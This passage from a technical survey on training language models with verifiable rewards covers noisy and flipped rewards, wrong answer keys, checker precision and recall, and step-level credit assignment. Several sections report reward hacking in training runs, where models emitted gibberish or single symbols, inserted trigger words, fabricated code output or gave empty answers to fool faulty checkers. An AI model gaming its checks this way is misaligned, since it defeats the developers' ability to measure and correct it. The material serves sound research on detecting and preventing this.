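The same formula covers flawed reasoning if the intended target is a sound chain of thought. In the theorem of Wen and colleagues, a sound chain reaches the right answer with probability α and a flawed one with probability β. A checker that never misjudges an answer therefore rewards a flawed chain with probability β and rejects a sound one with probability 1 − α. Substituting these for *a* and *b* gives

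$$J=1-\beta-(1-\alpha)=\alpha-\beta$$

This result comes from combining the two formulas, not from an experiment. It is consistent with the theorem, in which the gap between sound and flawed chains, (α − β)/σ, has the same form as *J*/σ. The theorem's main assumption, that α exceeds β, is equivalent to *J* being positive. *Checking the Checkers* likewise notes that a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a reward error if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

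With α at 90% and β at 30%, as in the earlier example, *J* is 0.6. A perfect answer checker is then as weak a signal for teaching sound reasoning as a reasoning checker that randomly accepts 30% of flawed chains and rejects 10% of sound ones. If the answer checker also makes random errors, *J* is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the signal in favor of soundness falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

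The comparison holds for averages, but some flawed chains reach the correct answer more often than others. The shortcut in that example succeeds 95% of the time and sound reasoning 90%, so *J* for the shortcut is −0.05, even though *J* for flawed chains as a whole is 0.6. Experiments with random errors are therefore better evidence about scattered lucky guesses than about reliable shortcuts.

### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

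In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards for a random share of the problems, so that every wrong response to those problems earned 1 and every right one earned 0. They used PPO with four responses per problem and no KL penalty.

Without reversals, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, where *J* is 0.2, it still peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training failed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40% but learned noticeably more slowly.

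Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Its accuracy fell to zero when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Its weaker starting ability may explain this. If a model solves 10% of its problems and 30% of rewards are reversed, about 79% of the rewarded responses are wrong. The average update still favors right answers, but it is small compared with the random variation, which may move the model so far that it stops producing right answers.

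Lv and colleagues suspected that Qwen tolerated the errors because wrong responses still contained useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to". Each of 40 phrases was worth 1/40 of a point, with a penalty for repetition. Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.21% on MATH-500 with this reward alone. Accuracy later declined because the model kept revisiting its earlier reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the answer.

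The phrase reward shows that most of the rise from 5% does not require information about which answers are right. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning in wrong responses is valuable, because the team took the phrases from a model trained with correct rewards, so the list passed on some of what that model had learned. The original 40% result can also be explained without assuming that this reasoning is valuable, since a *J* of 0.2 still favors right answers on average. MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5 models can rise for reasons unrelated to better reasoning, as the gains from coin tosses show.

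### Flipping groups or single responses

In GRPO, reversing a whole group has a simple effect. Every reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, so every advantage changes sign and keeps its size. If this happens with probability *f*, the expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'_i]=(1-f)A_i-fA_i=(1-2f)A_i$$

which again equals *J* times the original, since *a* and *b* are both *f*.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared such reversals with errors that strike single responses. They trained two models on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and scored them mainly by the share of tests their programs passed on 90 other problems. These are the best scores during training with an error rate of 10%:

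| What the errors reverse | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for a single response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors in single responses or single test results harm training more, although those rows are based on only one or two runs each. Lv and colleagues expected the opposite because they argued that flipping the rewards of single responses would only make rewards sparser.

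The group baseline may explain this. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, reversing the rewards for the whole group leaves them equal, so the model does not change. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, at least one wrong response is rewarded in 57% of such groups. These false rewards favor no particular response on average, but they add noise where there was none, and GRPO magnifies that noise when only one response is rewarded.

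Even errors with the same *a* and *b* can produce different updates. Suppose the checker accepts all wrong answers in a group with probability *a* = 0.1 and, independently, rejects all right answers with probability *b* = 0.2. The advantages then stay the same in 72% of groups, change sign in 2%, and become zero in the other 26%, where all the rewards are equal. The average advantage is again 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 of the original, but with less variation than if the errors reversed the signs in 15% of groups.

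For whole-group reversals, the team also tried higher rates on Qwen3-8B. Late in training, the average score was within one percentage point of the error-free run at rates up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be more than one point. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a single run with 30% reversals scored as well as one without reversals.

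Hou flipped individual verdicts while training OLMo-2-1B on grade-school math problems. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from correct rewards. Qwen3-8B also achieved 91% of its gain in the Python experiment when 10% of individual responses had their verdicts flipped, so the two results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. With 30% flipped, Hou's runs achieved 61% and 83% of the gain, measured partway through training.

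Using the same faulty checker to choose the best of 32 answers worked much less well than training with it. Choosing this way kept 57% of the possible gain when 10% of the checker's verdicts were wrong, and 14% when 30% were wrong. Training tolerates errors better because it averages over thousands of verdicts, whereas a single wrong verdict can decide which answer is chosen.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

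Random errors change from one pass through the training data to the next, but a mistake in the answer key stays the same. Its effect depends on whether the model ever gives the key's wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the mistake active if the model gives that answer and inactive if it never does.

With an inactive key, every response gets a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group and *J* for that problem is zero. With an active key, responses that match the wrong answer get a positive advantage and correct responses get a negative one. If 40% of the model's wrong responses match the key, *J* is −0.4.

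The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 competition problems and replaced part of the key either with text the model was unlikely to produce or with wrong answers from its own responses. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

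The untrained model scored 24.8. Active wrong keys did more harm than inactive ones at every error rate, but the difference was small between 30% and 70%. At 90%, the model still improved greatly with 80 correct keys when the wrong keys were inactive, but it ended up worse than before training when they were active. On three tests outside mathematics, the gap was already 8 points at 50%.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also used a model's own errors. They found that many of the supposedly incorrect labels in *Spurious Rewards*, which had seemed to work almost as well as correct ones, were right, because some problems had several valid answers and the checker had missed answers written in another form. They removed 16.4% of the data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest.

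Training with only wrong answer keys left accuracy on MATH-500 9.0 points lower than training with correct keys, about the same as rewarding answer format alone. Across the benchmarks, the accuracy gap grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%. The model received far more reward during training on wrong keys than on correct ones because it already tended to give those wrong answers. After training on wrong keys, its responses were shorter, and it solved fewer problems than the base model when given repeated attempts.

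Random labels can be worse than the model's own wrong answers, however. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Most of these labels would be inactive, so a possible cause is the large advantage GRPO gives to a lone response that happens to match.

The team found that human mistakes did similar harm. Of 600 sampled training questions that ask for a database query, 62% had errors in the question or its reference query. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than on a corrected version.

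### Why both titles can be right

*Checking the Checkers* attributes the conflicting conclusions, "good enough" and "destructive", to different kinds of error. When rewards are randomly reversed in 20% of groups, each problem still gets correct rewards four times as often as reversed ones. Wrong answer keys for 20% of problems instead push the model towards the same wrong answers on every pass, and training on the other problems can counteract this only through shared parameters.

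The titles also make the results sound more different than they are. At an error rate of 10%, whole-group reversals lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 0.6 points late in training, with a wide margin of uncertainty, and wrong keys lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's by 1.5 points. The tasks and models differ, so these figures cannot show which kind of error is worse at a given rate. The direct comparison by Yang and colleagues shows only that wrong keys do more harm when the model can match them.

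When a flawed solution reaches the correct answer by luck, the reward resembles a random error, because the same approach will usually fail next time. When the solution uses a shortcut that works for that particular problem, the reward resembles one from a wrong answer key, because the shortcut earns it on every pass. But the answer check still rewards sound solutions to that problem, while a wrong key penalizes them.

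### Correcting for known error rates

If *a* and *b* are known, developers can replace each reward *r* with

$$r'=\frac{r-a}{J}$$

For *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Right responses then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, as with a perfect checker. But the correction magnifies the random variation in rewards, especially when *J* is small. GRPO's scaling would undo the correction, so developers have to apply it after the scaling. If the error rates are the same for every problem, the correction mostly acts like a higher learning rate, because it adds no information about which verdicts were wrong.

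Corrections can help more when error rates differ. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method by Cai and colleagues that needs only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers. It estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected responses to a small second model. When the checker rejected right answers because of their format, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Another correction raised scores by up to 6.7 points with trained reward models.

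These methods assume that reward errors depend only on whether a response is right. Wrong answer keys violate this assumption, and Zhu and Kang found that the method of Cai and colleagues did not help even when given the true error rates. With half the keys wrong, that method and four other variants of GRPO, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, scored at least 3.1 points lower than ordinary GRPO with correct keys.

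Repairing the keys worked better. Yang and colleagues observed that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate even on problems with wrong keys, because the model was learning from the problems with correct keys. Their method replaces a key with the most common answer if that answer has been growing more common and also ranked first in earlier passes. With half the keys wrong, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong keys were active and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were inactive. With 90% active wrong keys, the method's average score was only 25.1.

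Neither approach does much about solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Their answers already match a correct key, so the key needs no repair. Knowing α and β would let a developer rescale the rewards, but not distinguish a sound response from a flawed one with the same answer.

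## When answer checkers accept wrong answers

Answer checkers reward some responses whose final answer is wrong, as well as flawed solutions that reach the right answer. A model can learn to produce certain kinds of these wrong answers, so an error that was rare at the start of training can come to account for most of the rewards.

### How checkers work

A rule-based checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from a response, removes formatting differences, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer. Simple checkers compare the two as text, while others first convert both into mathematical expressions. Either kind can miss an equivalence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a checker with brittle rules, which may reject a response ending in 12/36 when the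 reference answer is 1/3. Other equivalences depend on context, such as 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. The conversion can also fail, and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a reference answer can change the expression.

A model-based checker is a language model that reads the reference answer and the response's answer, often along with the question, and judges whether the two answers match. A generative checker writes out its reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative one gives only the verdict. Such a model can recognize that 180 minutes is 3 hours without a rule for converting units. But the text of the answer can also sway its verdict. In a training run reported in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the checker accepted answers that consisted of a single meaningless symbol.

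### How often checkers are wrong

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong model's answers to problems from four training sets. Precision was above 0.99. *Checking the Checkers* reports average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, with a drop to 0.78 on the most challenging set. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

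Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation. Accuracy also depends on how developers set up the checker. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In one checker's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. Xin also found a rule that wrongly accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of 0.01% would.

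On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At the language-model checker's error rates, if a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, about 62% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Another model-based checker, a reward model cited in *Checking the Checkers*, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

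Unit tests for code often accept wrong programs, because a program can work on the few inputs tested and fail on others. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that the public tests it examined accepted 9% to 18% of wrong programs. A rejection is therefore better evidence than an acceptance. Deliberate attempts to pass the tests succeed more often. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

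### Errors that a model can learn to cause

A random error is equally likely whatever else a response contains, so a model cannot learn to cause it. On average, random errors only weaken the training signal, by the factor *J*. A systematic error depends on a feature of the response or the problem. If a checker wrongly rewards a feature of responses, training makes that feature more common, which raises the checker's error rate.

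Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by training models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They used a perfect checker and built one fault at a time into it. After 500 training steps, they measured accuracy on 500 new problems:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
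| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers written in a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The untrained models had scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Sampling the untrained Qwen model less randomly raised its score to 53.3%, so the models whose scores stalled in the 60s had learned fairly little beyond sampling less randomly.

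When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50. GRPO then had hardly any differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. With the polite-word fault, the model added the word at the start and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, but with the programming-word fault, it wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output.

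To predict which faults do the most damage, the team defined the conditional advantage of a feature *t*:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\left[A^*(y)\mid y\text{ contains }t\right]$$

Here *A*\*(*y*) is the advantage that a perfect checker would give response *y*, and the average runs over the sampled responses that contain the feature. *C* is positive if responses with the feature are right more often than others. The team then ran the experiment with 51 different three-word phrases, each of which earned a reward in one run. Four of the runs show the pattern:

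| Responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tended to accompany right answers spread along with them, and accuracy levelled off early. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers ruined the model if they were common and faded if they were rare. The checker gave full reward to every response that contained one of these phrases, but the rare ones probably faded because the model got better at solving the problems faster than the phrases spread, which left them with little advantage over actually solving the problem.

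The initial error rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a checker will harm training. In another experiment, the checker accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a checker with a tolerance on both sides, but the results were worse, probably because the reward pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

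When the programming-word fault worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models did not exploit it. Relying on a fault that works half the time earns half a point on average, less than a model can earn once it has learned to solve most of the problems.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers did far less harm, even when the errors were systematic. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

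The faults were artificial and the task was simple, but the pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Hou found a similar contrast on grade-school word problems. Randomly flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts did little harm, but a checker that tested only the answer's format preserved just 16% to 30% of the gain from training. By the end of training, 97% of the model's responses had the right format.

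### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe the process with two quantities. Let *p* be the share of responses that the checker accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of correct responses is *p*(1 − *q*), and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[p(1-q)\big]=(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}-p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

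Training raises *p*, the share of responses the checker accepts. But the share of correct responses falls if *q*, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, grows fast enough. If *p* rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 30% to 50%, the share of correct responses falls from 42% to 40%. Accepted errors can keep increasing, because the more common they are, the more they contribute to each update. In the team's simulations, correctness rose when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

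The team also proves that the problems, responses and rewards recorded during training are not enough to show whether this is happening. The checker gives the same reward to a right answer and to a wrong one it accepts, so the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. A person or program that can work out the answers independently can still find the errors.

Moya and colleagues had a language model replace a row of digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The team had already trained the model on a mixture that included wrong answers the checker would accept, so the experiment shows how such errors spread but doesn't measure how often a model discovers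 them.

### Collapses with model-based checkers

Huang and colleagues saw a model discover a fault by itself. They used a rule-based checker and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck every answer the rules rejected. Training this second checker on examples of right and wrong verdicts raised its precision on those answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

After about 450 steps of reinforcement learning with the improved checker, rewards rose sharply, but the share of the same responses that GPT-4o judged correct did not. The model had begun to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy later collapsed. Its best score before the collapse was 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for a run with rules alone. A run with the original, less accurate version of the second checker reached 57.3% and showed no sign of exploitation.

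That version was also vulnerable, accepting about 24% of answers that contained only meaningless symbols when the team tested it directly. The team suspects that the model in training was too weak to find this fault. Larger checkers were less vulnerable on average, though not always. Discriminative checkers resisted nearly all of these attacks, perhaps because they write no reasoning that an answer can influence. In a training run with one of them, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and there was no late collapse.

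*Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the same generic opening, which the checker accepted even though it contained no solution. The paper also reports an experiment in which training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty responses. Trained step scorers can fail in similar ways.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

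Not every repeated error leads to a collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP dataset. One version of the reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but on held-out tasks the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed near 15% throughout. In an audit of all 2,821 such programs, about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests.

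These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program would pass the same tests every time. But the model did not learn to produce more of these programs. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and on the task where wrong programs continued to pass at the highest rate, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no simple feature to copy. A program also has to do most of what the task requires to pass even three tests, so the reward still favoured competent code. When right and wrong programs in a group both passed, they received the same credit, so the reward did not favour the wrong ones.

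Models trained with leaky tests ended 1.6 points lower on held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, which hints at harm. Five tasks accounted for most of that difference, and the result did not clearly recur in two other model families. The study covers only small models and short training runs, so it does not show that leaky tests are harmless for a model that can search for weaknesses in them.

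### Repairing and backing up the checker

The remedy for wrong rejections that takes the least compute is to consult a small model only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this. Using it in training raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and added 6% to training time. Most of the gain came from a benchmark the team had built from problems with hard-to-check answers. Without that benchmark, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. The rule-based checker graded the other benchmarks, so it may have missed some of the improvement.

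Huang and colleagues' successful run used the same order, with a general model not specially trained to check answers. The run scored 2.3 points higher than rules alone and took 25.7% more training time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker mattered most where answers were hard to verify, and that the choice of checker probably mattered less for numerical competition answers.

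This arrangement reduces wrong rejections but does not protect against wrong acceptances, because the rule passes nearly every wrong answer on to the checking model. With the error rates Cai and colleagues measured, and assuming independent errors, wrong rejections would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but wrong acceptances would rise from zero to 33.6%, and *J* would drop from 0.90 to 0.65. Adding a second checker therefore helps only if it accepts few wrong answers, including those that a model in training might learn to write.

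Developers can also train a checker on the failures they find. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, this cut the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original checker. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained checkers 9% to 31% of the time.

For code, the obvious fix is better tests. Zhang shows that developers can find weak tests before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and comparing the original tests with stricter ones. The resulting leakiness scores closely tracked where wrong rewards later occurred, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those rewards. Writing better tests is harder to automate than finding weak ones. In an audit of software tasks, 62% of the new tests that language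 models wrote were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

Another approach is to use a trusted check that takes more resources to run, but only some of the time. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten, the runs that had stalled kept improving, though more slowly than with a perfect checker throughout. The runs that had collapsed needed it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the rewarded feature but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so the models learned only from the trusted steps.

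Moya and colleagues instead audited individual accepted responses. Their method lowers the probability of the errors the audits find and adjusts the update so that, to a first approximation, it does not slow the rise in accepted responses. On the digit task, accuracy was 97.2% when they audited every accepted response, 95.2% when they audited a quarter, and 2.2% when they audited none. The audits were always right and the errors were all of one simple kind, so auditing a quarter of the responses was enough for the model to learn what to avoid. Rare or varied errors would probably require more audits.

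## Working out from final answers which steps helped

Even a perfect answer checker gives only one verdict per response, which doesn't show which steps led to the answer. Software can estimate each step's contribution without anyone judging the reasoning. It stops the response after each step, has the model finish it several times, and checks the answers. The share of right answers estimates the chance of success from that point, and a step's credit is the change in that estimate from before the step to after it. If 30% of continuations succeed before a step and 70% succeed after it, the step earns +0.4.

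According to Pang and Wang's identity, this change also equals the average credit a token receives under an outcome reward. Sampling continuations therefore reduces the noise in the credit without changing its average. With nine continuations at each point, the +0.4 still has a standard error of about 0.22, which falls to about 0.04 with 256.

### Sampling continuations at every step

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) built this procedure into PPO, replacing the value model that normally predicts the chance of success. The software splits each response into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and samples nine continuations from each boundary. Every token in a step gets the same credit. The model does not train on the continuations, which are used only to estimate success rates.

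The team checked PPO's value model against success rates measured from 256 continuations per point. Given five possible next steps, the value model picked the best one little more often than chance for most of the training run. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response, whereas sampling became more accurate there because the outcome was closer to settled.

The team trained two models on MATH and GSM8K with a reward for right final answers. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods they tried, with a wider margin over PPO on the harder MATH problems. Each training step took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

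| Model | Time per step, PPO | Time per step, VinePPO | Steps needed | Total time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

The figures for the smaller model are not quite consistent, since one-ninth as many steps at 380 seconds each would make training only 1.9 times as fast. Using one or three continuations instead of nine lowered accuracy and slowed training overall.

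These responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and the compute needed rises quickly with the number of steps. If a response has ten equal steps, generating nine continuations from each step boundary takes roughly 45 times as many tokens as the response itself. With 100 steps, it takes about 450 times as many.

### Making the model answer early

In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this computation by having the model answer immediately instead of continuing its reasoning. Their software cuts the chain of thought before sentences with words such as "however" or "wait" and samples five short answers at each cut, with 10 to 20 cuts per response. A training step still took about 20 minutes on eight A100 processors.

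Many steps don't immediately change accuracy, because the model may need several of them before it can answer. The method therefore gives such a step part of the next change in accuracy, reduced by 30% for each step until that change and looking at most four steps ahead. If accuracy rises by 0.4 two steps later, the earlier step earns about +0.20. The software adds these step rewards to the usual outcome reward.

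The aim was to shorten the reasoning of models that had already learned to reason at length. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, the results were:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 12,605 | 82.4% | 4,960 |
| PPO, outcome reward | 29.0% | 11,111 | 82.3% | 3,968 |
| PPO, step rewards without sharing | 28.8% | 8,638 | 81.1% | 2,990 |
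| PPO, step rewards with sharing | 29.2% | 7,065 | 82.2% | 2,400 |

Step rewards cut the length of the reasoning roughly in half and left accuracy almost unchanged. They may also discourage useful checks, because a step that confirms a correct result doesn't raise accuracy and so earns no credit of its own, just like a step that adds nothing.

### Responses that share a beginning

VinePPO discards its continuations after scoring them, but tree-shaped sampling can keep them for training. The model starts one response and branches at several points, and each path through the tree is a complete response that can be used for both scoring and training. If responses have four equal parts and the tree splits in two after each of the first three, generating eight responses takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 parts instead of 32. However, estimates become less reliable later in the response because each of the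 last branching points has only two responses after it. TreeRL, one such method, branches at tokens where the model was especially uncertain what to write.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that ordinary GRPO already does a weak form of this whenever responses in a group happen to start with the same text. For a set *S* of responses with the same beginning, the advantages on each shared token add up to

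$$\sum_{i\in S}A_i=|S|\,\frac{\operatorname{mean}(r_i: i\in S)-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO therefore treats the shared beginning as if its reward were the average reward of the responses that start with it. In the example with the primes below 20, suppose that rollouts 1, 2 and 4 start with the same correct list. Two of the three reach 77, so the list has an average reward of 2/3, compared with 0.375 for the whole group. Its advantage is then +0.60 in each response, or +1.81 in total, the same total as before.

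The proof assumes that all tokens in a group have equal weight, as in DAPO, and that training updates the model only once per batch. It only regroups the terms of GRPO's update, so it does not show that GRPO's credit assignment is less noisy than it seemed.

In a training run with groups of six responses, 99.8% of groups contained some overlap. This includes groups where two responses shared only their first few words. The overlap grew as the model improved and its responses became more alike.

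Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in GRPO's weighting. If three responses share a beginning and only one of them does well, the beginning can get a negative advantage three times over, which also makes the good response less likely. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the credit of each shared token by the number of responses that share it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. For a smaller Llama model, accuracy rose by 1.6 points without the penalty and fell by 0.2 points with it. The extra computation took about ten seconds per run. But the division gives a rare beginning as much weight as a common one, so the expected update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

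### High credit for invalid steps

All of these methods measure whether a step makes the right answer more likely. Suppose a model's reasoning has gone wrong and its chance of success has fallen to 20%. It then writes a memorized answer that does not follow from anything before it, and the chance rises to 100%. This step receives a credit of +0.8, the highest in the solution. GRPO would spread the credit evenly over the response, while continuation sampling concentrates it on the invalid step.

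Steps can also get too little blame. In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples, the task is to find *g*(4), given *f*(*x*) = 2*x* − 3 and *g*(*f*(*x*)) = 5 − 4*x*. The model should find the *x* that makes *f*(*x*) equal 4, but it sets *x* to 4, and this step earns −0.6. It then substitutes 5 for *x* in 5 − 4*x*, though its own approach requires 4. This second mistake earns 0 because the solution had already failed.

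In another example, the model correctly simplifies a sum of fractions, but two consecutive routine steps receive credits of −0.3 and +0.4. Sampling noise could cause this, because both credits depend on the success rate estimated between the two steps. If that estimate is too low by chance, the first step gets too little credit and the second too much.

The gap between helpful and valid steps also appears when developers use continuation sampling to label steps for training a step scorer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. On a scale from 0 to 100, a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on labels from continuation sampling got 28.9, while one trained from the same base model on human labels got 56.5. The two training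 sets also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

### What final answers can reveal about a step

Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether a learner can get by without feedback on individual steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, assume that each of *H* steps has a hidden reward and that the learner sees only the total. The learner chooses the step rewards whose sums best fit *n* recorded totals. When it uses them to predict the average reward of a new policy, its error is at most of the order of

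$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *N* is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. *C* measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest factor by which that policy makes any pairing of a situation and an action more common than it was in the data. For a fixed *C*, the amount of data needed grows with the cube of *H*, not exponentially.

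If the first half of a response is overrated and the second half is underrated by the same amount, the errors cancel in the total. But if many responses pass through the same situation and then separate, errors that cancel in one response's total show up in another's.

This argument is weaker for language models, because the situation in which a model writes each token is the entire text so far, and once two texts differ, they never become the same again. Jia and colleagues note that *C* then essentially becomes the corresponding factor for whole responses. If a new policy makes each of 100 steps in some response 10% more likely, the factor is 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 14,000.

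The paper also supports using the change in success rate as a step reward. Maximizing this change, measured under any fixed policy, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the success rate itself can fail. For example, ten steps at a success rate of 0.9 would earn a total of 9, while two steps at 1.0 would earn only 2.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final results it takes to tell whether one particular step was valid. The paper treats texts with the same meaning as the same state, and assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between a valid and a flawed start. Later steps can blur this difference by repairing an early error or by spoiling a sound beginning. If the difference is Δ² right after the step and *d* steps remain, a test with a total error rate of at most ε needs

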